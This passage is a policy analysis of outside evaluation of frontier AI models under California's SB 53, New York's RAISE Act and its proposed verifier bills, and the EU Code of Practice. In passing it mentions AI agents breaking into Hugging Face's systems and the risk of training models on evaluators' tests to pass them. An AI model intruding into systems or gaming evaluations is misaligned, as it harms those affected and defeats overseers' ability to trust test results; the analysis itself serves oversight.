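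SB 53 accounts for only part of this openness. In a letter supporting the bill, quoted in the September analyses, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It argued that the law would matter later, when competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, but the minimum for outside evaluation is so far below what OpenAI and SecureBio disclosed that a company could cut back a great deal and still comply.

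### Is there any verification in "trust but verify"?

ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but objects to making it the national standard. Its main complaint is that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and ARI expects it to catch only fairly egregious cases. ARI also objects that the law sets no minimum for the commitments, so a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI notes that Newsom described the bill as doing "a little, not enough".

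Ziosi and colleagues defend the law in the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*. They argue that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws and government bodies check the companies' claims. They also note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

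Some of these authors have a personal connection to the policy they defend. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar helped write both. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. This experience gives them detailed knowledge of the law, but they are not neutral judges of it.

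The text of the law supports ARI on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that companies send it, and it receives companies' own summaries of internal risks. The Attorney General can sue. But SB 53 gives neither a specific power to inspect a model, repeat a test or send in an evaluator. The Attorney General could use general investigative powers or seek documents in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a particular company. Resources are also limited. Before the bill passed, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year for all its work under the law, and that estimate did not include a model testing program.

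The Carnegie paper makes a stronger case when it defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. California now requires large developers to make enforceable public statements, from which legislators can see which companies involve outsiders at all. But to write a good rule on outside evaluation, legislators would also need to know how much access evaluators get, who pays them, and whether they are free to publish bad news. The July 8 text would have supplied much of this information from the start, at far less cost than an audit. It would have been worth keeping even if the legislature was right that the market was not ready for mandatory audits.

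The two sides agree that SB 53 is incomplete. The Carnegie paper says it should not be "the final chapter" and that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The state took up part of that work in 2026 with SB 813, which concerns the approval of AI auditors.

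## New York's RAISE Act and the bill to add outside verification

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original bill required an annual independent audit, but legislators removed that requirement in June 2025, days before the Senate passed the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite modeled on SB 53, so the law requires developers only to disclose how they use outsiders. Two matching bills from 2026, S10373 in the Senate and A11636 in the Assembly, would require an annual outside check.

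### The audit in the original bill

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06453*, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate three weeks later. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reproduces a memo in which Bores said AI companies need to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents.

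The audit clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) followed SB 1047 almost word for word. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have required them to have a third party audit their compliance each year with the section listing their main duties, publish a redacted report, and send a copy to the Attorney General.

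New York's bill was tougher than SB 1047 on developers that skipped the audit, because it allowed penalties for any violation of the section, while SB 1047 mostly reserved them for cases of actual harm or imminent danger. But the New York bill was weaker on auditors, since it provided for no state rules to govern them, no public body to vet them, and no penalty if they lied. The audit duty would have begun when the law took effect, 90 days after signing. If Hochul had signed this text on December 19, 2025, when she signed the final bill, developers would have needed an auditor by March 2026.

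As under SB 1047, the auditor would have judged more than paperwork. The section barred a developer from using or releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or crimes. It also required test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and safety protocols specific enough for a third party to check.

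### How the audit disappeared

According to BillTrack50's *NY S06953*, the three Senate texts are dated March 27, June 3 and June 10, 2025, and the Senate passed the bill on June 12. The audit appears in the first two texts but not the third.

| Text | Annual outside check | Who would see the report | Maximum penalty for a developer (first / later violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2025 | Compliance with the section on developers' duties | The public (redacted); the Attorney General | 5% / 15% of computing costs for training its frontier models |
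| June 3, 2025 | The same | The public (redacted); the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General | $10 million / $30 million |
| June 10, 2025 (passed) | None | – | $10 million / $30 million |
| S8828, the amended Act (2026) | None | – | $1 million / $3 million |
| S10373 (proposed 2026) | Compliance with the developer's own framework, and some of its statements | The public (summary); the state AI office and the Attorney General, on request | $1 million / $3 million |

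On June 3, the New York State Senate kept the audit requirement but changed the recipient of the redacted report from the Attorney General to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Both offices could still have demanded a version with redactions only where federal law required them. The Senate's June 10 text dropped the audit requirement, so it was not in the bill that reached Hochul.

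The removal followed worries about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. The cost objection is weak, as it was with SB 1047, because an audit would probably cost a small fraction of what these companies spend on computing. Effectiveness was a more serious problem because the bill would have required companies to hire auditors within months, without any test of the auditors' competence or independence. Legislators could have fixed this by delaying the audit and having an agency write rules first, which is roughly what S10373 now proposes.

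The June 10 text also dropped whistleblower protections that had covered contractors and unpaid advisers who assess the risk of critical harm. MultiState reports that Bores's office argued that state labor law already covered most or all of the conduct. Legislators also removed the requirement that protocols be specific enough for a third party to check. The new text instead required the protocol to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the law, although the bill no longer gave third parties any role.

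### What the amended Act asks about third parties

New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's whole text with California's, and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the resulting amendments, S8828, on March 27, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*).

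The RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's S8828, has the same two provisions on outsiders as SB 53. A large frontier developer's framework must cover its use of third parties, and its transparency reports must cover the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the framework and transparency-report duties in the two states identical. New York's wording is slightly stricter, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" third parties, while in California it must describe how it "approaches" using them. The difference matters little for a company that uses no third parties, because it has nothing to describe.

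New York's rulemaking power is a more important difference. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could use this power to make developers disclose how much access evaluators had, who paid them and whether they were free to publish. California's legislature declined to require these disclosures. The office probably could not require an audit, because its power is over information that developers report or publish.

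Under the Act, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can bring in outside testers before having to publish a transparency report.

Hochul's amendments left less for an auditor to check if the legislature restored the audit requirement. They removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk and the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. An auditor would mostly check whether the developer followed its own framework and met its duties to publish and report.

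### What a verifier would do under S10373

Gounardes introduced S10373 on May 15, 2026. The New York State Senate (2026) text would require every large frontier developer to engage a "third party verifier" each year to write a report on four matters:

- whether the developer has complied with its framework, and any instances where it has not
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail for anyone to judge compliance
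- whether the developer's redactions to its published documents were lawful
- whether its statements to the public or to government about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance are inconsistent with the report's findings

The verification the bill would add is mainly a compliance audit, which a verifier could complete without testing a model. In the earlier pathogen test example, a verifier would have correctly reported that the company kept its promise, even though a biologist with a search tool could still get dangerous help from the model.

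The last two items go further than the audits California considered. Under S10373, an outside verifier would receive the unredacted framework and transparency reports and judge what the company had removed. The check on statements could catch a company that publicly called its pathogen test thorough while internal records showed that staff thought it inadequate. But the verifier would compare public statements only with their own findings, so a verifier who checked only whether the test took place would have no finding that contradicted the company.

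The item on clarity partly replaces the dropped rule on specific protocols. The verifier could report that a promise to use outside testers "as appropriate" is too vague to check, but the developer would not have to rewrite it. SB 53 already gives companies a reason to promise little, and an annual check of their promises would give them another.

On the same day, Gounardes introduced a second bill that would address this and make S10373 much more useful. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* concerns minimum standards for developers' frameworks. The state office would set these standards to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk, according to the summary in Legilist's *S 10456*. If the standards required testing with search tools, the framework in the example would have to include that testing, and a verifier could check that it took place.

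### Who could be a verifier

The bill defines a verifier as a person, "other than an affiliate of a large frontier developer", whom a large frontier developer engages to verify compliance with its framework. The existing Act defines an affiliate as anyone who controls, is controlled by, or shares common control with another person, directly or through intermediaries. The bill therefore excludes a developer's parent company and subsidiaries. It also appears to exclude a rival's subsidiary, because it refers to "a" large frontier developer and not "the" developer under review.

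A minority investor is not an affiliate, so the bill also bars financial stakes. A developer could not hire a verifier if either had a financial stake in the other, or make the verifier's pay depend on the results. The bill does not define a financial stake. It also would not stop a developer from hiring a firm that helped write the framework under review, or from replacing a harsh verifier with a more lenient one the following year.

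The bill would not require verifiers to have relevant expertise until 2029. Until then, a developer could choose any verifier that met the independence tests, even one person with no technical background. The state office would have to set up an accreditation process by July 1, 2028, and from January 1, 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the work. Accredited verifiers would need staff or contractors with expertise in corporate compliance and frontier model safety, and would have to show that they can address conflicts of interest. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time after they leave.

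The bill's bar on financial stakes would end in 2029, which its drafters may not have intended. It applies only to verifiers that developers choose freely "prior to January first, two thousand twenty-nine", and the paragraph on accredited verifiers does not repeat it. From 2029, the law would still exclude affiliates and forbid pay that depends on results, but it would leave shareholdings to the office's accreditation rules. The office would almost certainly restrict them, but the legislature could easily keep the bar in force by moving it to a paragraph without an end date.

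### Access, secrecy and penalties

The developer would have to give the verifier everything it had submitted to the state office under the Act. That includes incident reports and the regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, neither of which the public can obtain. The verifier would also get unredacted versions of published documents and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The bill does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model. But the office's rules, also due by July 2028, would have to set a level of access that allows "a meaningful assessment", which could include both.

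The developer would have to keep the full report for at least five years. The office and the Attorney General could inspect the unredacted report on request, but nobody would have to send it to them. The bill would also let state agencies withhold the report from the public.

The verifier would have 60 days after finishing the report to publish a summary, and the developer would have 15 more days to link to it from its website. The summary could not include anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This is more open than the audit clause California removed from SB 53, which would have given the public only anonymized, combined results. Because the verifier would publish the summary, the developer would find it harder to soften bad news, although a contract could let the developer review the summary first. Until the office's rules specify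 what the summary must contain, a verifier could publish a few uninformative sentences.

A developer that failed to comply with the new section would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As under SB 53, the first penalty might be no more than the cost of the skipped audit, so the threat of a second penalty does more to deter developers from skipping it. An unfavorable report would not itself bring a penalty, but a developer's failure to follow its own framework is already a violation, and the report could give the Attorney General the evidence to sue.

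The bill's penalties apply only to developers, so a verifier who wrote a false report or never published the summary would face none. SB 1047, by contrast, set penalties of up to $10 million for auditors. After accreditation begins, though, the office could revoke a dishonest verifier's accreditation.

The bill would take effect 30 days after becoming law, though not before the RAISE Act itself. As under SB 1047, the first checks would take place before the state's rules for them were in place. The gap could be longer than under SB 1047, but S10373 at least sets some tests of independence that would apply in the meantime. It also requires the office to review its rules every year, considering gaps in verification and changes in the market.

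### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has left committee. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* records only the bill's referral to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, and Smith Moses, another bill tracker, lists no co-sponsors. The New York State Assembly (2026) printed the identical A11636 on July 29, at the request of Assemblymember Jordan Wright, and referred it to the Committee on Science and Technology. New York bills do not carry over between two-year sessions, so if the legislature does not pass them by the end of December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

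Public positions on these two bills are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from related bills. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes blamed "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" for making the original Act harder to pass, but that lobbying concerned the whole Act. Companies could reasonably repeat the 2025 objections about cost and effectiveness, and the objection about effectiveness still has some force for the years before accreditation.

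Supporters of outside checks have turned to a larger bill, S10731 or "RAISE Act 2.0", which Gounardes and Wright introduced at the end of October 2026. It would have state-licensed examiners evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. It would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, including those with no public product and little revenue. In StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, or companies will "run circles around them". He also complained that outside researchers had only a few days and limited access to company information when they investigated a July incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of the machine learning platform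 Hugging Face.

Snyder's argument supports expert examiners with guaranteed access more than it supports S10373, which would leave access mostly to later rules and wait until 2029 to address expertise. But RAISE Act 2.0 would also let the state limit developers' computing power. According to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, its maximum penalties would be $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The computing limits and the penalties are both likely to provoke much stronger opposition than an annual report would. RAISE Act 2.0 was before the Senate Rules Committee in early November.

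Either bill would give a lot of work to a very new office. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Funding should be less of an obstacle than recruitment, because the Act charges large frontier developers for the office's costs.

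In November, New York announced a state-backed research center at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the center unreleased models or internal records. A developer probably could not hire the center as a verifier under S10373 either, because a verifier must be a "person", which the Act defines in terms of individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations.

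## The EU Code of Practice and independent external evaluators

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent evaluators test their most capable models before release, with two exemptions, and to giving outside evaluators access afterwards. None of the American laws and bills covered so far requires outsiders to test the model itself. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, does not itself require outside testing.

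### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Recital 114, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, calls for testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals explain a law and do not create duties of their own, but this one makes it hard to argue that the Act always requires external testing.

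The Code turns the Act's general duty into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow the Code can show that they comply with the Act with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. But the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

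A company that does not sign the Code still has to obey the Act. It must show how its other measures ensure compliance, according to *EU's general purpose AI code* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. It would not have to follow the Code's rules on outside evaluators. It could argue that thorough testing by its own staff is enough, but it would have to make that case without an agreed template, and the Commission would decide whether such testing is enough.

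The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the 21 are small companies that probably have no model in the systemic-risk class. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

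The Commission could make the Code harder to avoid by giving it general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a type of binding secondary law. The Decoder says this would give the external tests the force of law, but presents that only as its interpretation.

### When outsiders must test a model

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter contains the main rule. In addition to its own evaluations, a signatory must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, unless one of the two exemptions applies.

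The rule applies to each risk separately, so a model might qualify for an exemption on manipulation but still need outside testing on cyberattacks. Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

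The testing is part of a full risk assessment, which the company must complete before it places the model on the EU market. The company must repeat the assessment if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a major incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must also update the assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so an update does not always require new outside testing.

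This rule mostly does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The company commits to assessing such models throughout development, but with lighter tests that do not have to meet the standards in the appendix. This leaves a gap when a company uses a powerful model for its own research for months before release.

#### The "similarly safe" exemption

A company does not need outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison has three conditions:

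- The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in the models' design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

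The reference model must also meet conditions. Either it was on the market before the Code was published, or it has been through the full assessment, the company has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has received its report. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

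This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, where more outside testing would reveal little. It should rarely cover a company's next flagship model, because those are built to score higher.

The exemption's weakness is that no outsider needs to have tested the reference model. Any model on the market before July 10, 2025 can qualify as a reference without going through the Code's assessment. An exempt model can also become the reference for the next one once the company has completed the rest of the assessment. A company could therefore, in principle, release a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, without an outsider testing any of them. The catch-all wording in the third condition gives the AI Office a basis for objecting, but the Code does not expressly require a comparison with the first model in the series.

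#### The exemption when no evaluator is available

The second exemption applies if the company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying any evaluators it identifies. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. Under this exemption, the company may rely on its own tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

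The company initially decides whether either exemption applies and justifies its decision in its Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can give a company acting in good faith another 15 business days. The AI Office may therefore not learn until the day of release that no outsider tested the model.

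#### An example

Suppose a company released a model in March after a full assessment and plans to release a successor in October. The new model scores 61 on the lightweight biology benchmarks and the old one scores 62, which meets the second condition. But the new model can also search scientific databases and work unattended for hours. The company can foresee that these abilities might make the model much more useful to someone developing a pathogen. The new model therefore doesn't meet the third condition, and the company needs outside evaluators for biological risk.

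In July the company opens a public call for 20 business days. Two groups apply, but one cannot securely handle an unreleased model, and the other has good security but no biologist. If the company's own search finds nobody better, the second exemption applies.

The company now has to decide based on its own results. Its framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50 percent of a set of dangerous tasks. Company staff measure 42 percent, then add the usual safety margin of 5 points and another 10 points because no outsider has tested the model. The total is 57, so the company cannot release the model until it has strengthened the safeguards and assessed the risk again.

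If the company had added only 2 points for the missing test, the total would have been 49 and the release could have gone ahead. The Code requires an appropriate margin but sets no figure, so how strict the exemption is depends on the company's own estimate, unless the AI Office challenges it.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organization with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to support this independence.

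It is unclear how this applies to evaluators whom the company pays. The Code does not ban fees, and a firm with many clients could probably accept a fee without depending on the client who paid it. This would be harder for a small nonprofit that earned most of its income from one developer. The California Report is stricter and classes all contractors as second parties.

A qualified evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, as well as technical skill and experience in testing models. It also needs appropriate information security, and it must agree to protect any commercial secrets it will see. The Code gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams in general, including a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of directly relevant work. The company chooses its evaluator and explains the choice to the AI Office. The Code does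 not set up a register of approved evaluators.

### Access, time and resources

An evaluator who can only send questions to the finished product may not discover what the model could do without its safeguards. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, both internal and external evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should also see the model's written reasoning and internal workings, such as its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a request). They should also get the information they need, which may include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results.

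Evaluators should also have enough time to design, run and analyze their tests. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The company must provide enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that might make the model look less capable than it is. The company may rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that the evaluator has enough staff.

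The Code requires tests to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could, and to reflect the tools the model will have in use. The test in the earlier pathogen example left out a search tool, so it would fall short under the Code if the company planned to offer the model with one.

A company also commits not to store or analyze the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without express permission. Otherwise the company could learn the questions and train a later model to pass the tests without making that model any safer.

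Much of this depends on how "adequate" and "as appropriate" are interpreted. A company could argue that the usual access through a programming interface is adequate for many tests. Security is a legitimate reason to limit deeper access, since each person with access to a model's internals increases the risk of theft. The Code tells companies to weigh that risk and put suitable protections in place.

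### What happens to the results

The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, so an unfavorable evaluation does not automatically block a release. The company must tell the AI Office whether and how the outside evaluators' findings influenced its decision. It must also describe in its Model Report the access and resources the evaluators received, or have the evaluators send this information directly to the AI Office. The Model Report must include any available reports by the evaluators, subject to confidentiality obligations, and the evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings.

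The AI Office thus gets much of the information about evaluators' access that California's legislators removed from SB 53. It receives the full Model Report, with redactions only where national security laws require them. The public gets far less, because a company must publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but it need not name the evaluators or describe their access.

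The Code does not require an outside compliance audit. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, but its own staff can do this. It needs outside security reviews only where its own expertise is inadequate. The state audit proposals have the opposite gap, since their auditors would check a company's compliance but would not have to test its models.

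### Access after release

A separate provision, Measure 3.5, covers models already on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things for each systemic risk:

- the most capable version on the market
- that version's written reasoning, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, with its reasoning if available

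The third item matters most to researchers. Customers can test the public product, but they normally cannot use a version trained to answer every request. Such a version can reveal dangerous knowledge that the public product's safeguards hide. A company can provide access through an API, at its own offices, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download the model. The duty does not apply to a risk if, for that risk, the model is similarly safe to a reference model or safer.

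Researchers must apply for this access, and the company must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications. It can set stricter criteria and admit fewer people for the version with the fewest safeguards. It may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train its models on their tests without express permission.

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an evaluator's account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

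- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have permission
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law, and if they come across such data, collect only what they need, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as they legally can
- do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers public safety
- do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others
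- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

The company writes that procedure, but the Code bars it from delaying publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

This protection is useful but narrow. Read in context, it covers evaluators the company admitted under this measure, and probably not a customer who finds a flaw through an ordinary account. Evaluators who test a model before release work under Appendix 3.5, which contains no such promise. A company that disliked their report could choose someone else for its next model. The promise binds only the company, so it would not stop a public prosecutor, and it does not change the US law on good-faith testing.

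### How the testing clause changed

The drafters published three drafts before the final text, and outside testing was among the most disputed subjects throughout.

| Text | Testing before release | Testing after release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" independent expert testing | Meaningful independent testing "as appropriate" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise or information to assess the risk | Exploratory testing by outsiders, with a safe harbor and suggested deadlines |
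| Third draft, March 2025 | Still required, with less room for companies to exempt themselves | Still required, without the numerical targets |
| Final text, July 2025 | Required unless the model is similarly safe or the company finds no qualified evaluator | Free access for selected evaluators, including to versions with few safeguards |

#### The first and second drafts

The first draft, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates to November 14, 2024, had the broadest clause on external testing. Signatories would have had to ensure enough independent expert testing before deployment, for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The draft mentioned no exemptions, but the drafters asked when outside testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and who would be a suitable evaluator in such an immature industry. The Decoder doubted whether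 the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models, and pointed out that testers would learn a great deal about a company's technology and have to keep it secret.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records providers' objections that there were too few evaluators for a strict mandate and that outside assessments might be unnecessary and onerous. Providers also feared that the clause on outside assessments would in practice require official approval before release. Other groups insisted on mandatory testing before deployment.

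The drafters tried to satisfy both sides by limiting the duty to two situations. A company would have needed outside assessors for a risk if it could not show that its model was no riskier than those already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. It could have relied on its own assessment if a good-faith search found nobody qualified. To answer the concern that this would amount to official approval, the drafters stressed that companies could reject the assessors' recommendations and would submit the results only at deployment.

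The first of these situations was seriously flawed because a company could have avoided outside testing by showing that its model was no worse than a dangerous model a competitor had already released. The final text reduces this problem by requiring the company to know the reference model well and to have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

The second draft gave more to researchers working after release. Its suggested targets included access within 30 days of a formal request and a policy that let researchers publish after a 60-day notification period. It also included protection from retaliation for evaluators working before release, which the final text omits.

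Industry groups also criticized this draft. CCIA Europe (2024), which represents technology companies, warned that the draft would endanger trade secrets and the security of AI models. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing practice, in which selected assessors worked under strict security and confidentiality rules. It argued for alternatives such as bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another paper in the register, argued that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

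The security objection was reasonable, and the final text partly addresses it by letting companies select evaluators and vary the security measures. Bug bounties are a poor substitute because they reward people for finding individual flaws in a product, but do not give anyone the time or the access to a model without safeguards needed to measure how dangerous the model could be.

#### The third draft and the argument over Recital 114

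The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on March 11, 2025, dropped the numerical targets but kept outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, found the safeguards considerably weaker overall than in the first draft, but welcomed changes since the second that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The Centre for European Policy, a think tank, thought the role of external evaluations was still unclear (Küsters, *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*).

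Industry now focused on a legal argument. Kroet (2025), in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, quoted Elias Papadopoulos of the lobby group DOT Europe, who complained that the draft required third-party assessment before and after deployment although the AI Act did not. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, also in the German register, cited Recital 114 and called for outside assessment to become optional. It added that the science of evaluation was young, that few experts could assess these risks, and that nobody had yet established good criteria for judging whether an outside test was valid.

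The industry groups read the Act correctly, but their conclusion does not follow. The Code is voluntary, and a company that prefers internal testing can refuse to sign and defend its methods to the Commission. The recital also includes the words "as appropriate", and the drafters of the second text explained that they were specifying when external assessment was appropriate. The industry groups' argument is stronger in practice, because a company cannot know in advance what alternative the Commission will accept, which puts pressure on it to sign.

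Soder and Oueslati (2025) made the opposing case in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, nine days after the third draft appeared. They argued that evaluators have so much discretion over how to test these models that a company can bias its own results. EU law already requires outside checks of medical devices, machines and very large online platforms, and they saw no reason to exempt AI models. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small company that builds on a large AI developer's model usually has to accept the developer's terms. They argued that mandatory assessments would give small companies independent information they could not obtain themselves.

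To address the shortage of evaluators, they proposed requiring outside assessment by default and exempting a company only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The guaranteed demand would encourage new evaluators to enter the market. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators and governments to help fund them.

#### The final text

The final text is close to this proposal. It makes outside testing the default, and companies can no longer skip it because they have their own expertise. Its example of a 20-business-day call for evaluators matches the proposed four-week search. Companies gained the exemption for similarly safe models. The Code does not include accreditation or the second draft's option of choosing an assessor that the AI Office has recognized.

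The role of independent experts also narrowed during drafting. The first draft suggested that they might review a company's framework, evidence and safeguards, and the second encouraged such reviews. The final version guarantees them a role before release only in evaluating the model.

CCIA Europe (2025) called the Code a "disproportionate burden" and said that signatories were worse off than companies that did not sign. The Commission says that signing reduces the burden. Either could be right about outside testing, because a non-signatory may save the cost of an evaluator but spend more on persuading the Commission that its own tests are good enough.

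### Experts appointed by the AI Office

Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission arrange its own evaluation of a model, whether or not the company has signed the Code. It can do so if the information it has requested from the company is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It may appoint outside experts to do the work, from that panel or elsewhere, and may demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

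The Commission's experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, while an evaluator under the Code must be independent only of the signatory and its subsidiaries and associates. An organization that depended on Google for its income could therefore test an Anthropic model under the Code, but the Commission could not appoint it. The Commission's experts must also have relevant expertise and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Members of the scientific panel must publish a declaration of their interests and may not take instructions from anyone.

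The Commission chooses these experts, so a company cannot replace them with more lenient ones. But Article 92 lets the Commission investigate without requiring it to test every model before release, so it supplements the Code's routine testing.

### Signatories' practice and enforcement since August 2026

Signatories' public documents show outside testing of the kind the Code describes, though not always for as long as it suggests. SecureBio could test versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced safeguards, which fits the Code's rule on access. But it had at most 15 business days, compared with the 20 that the Code calls appropriate for most risks and methods. This suggests that release schedules still leave evaluators little time, but it does not prove a breach, because the Code's figure is only an example and SecureBio may have had tests ready from earlier models.

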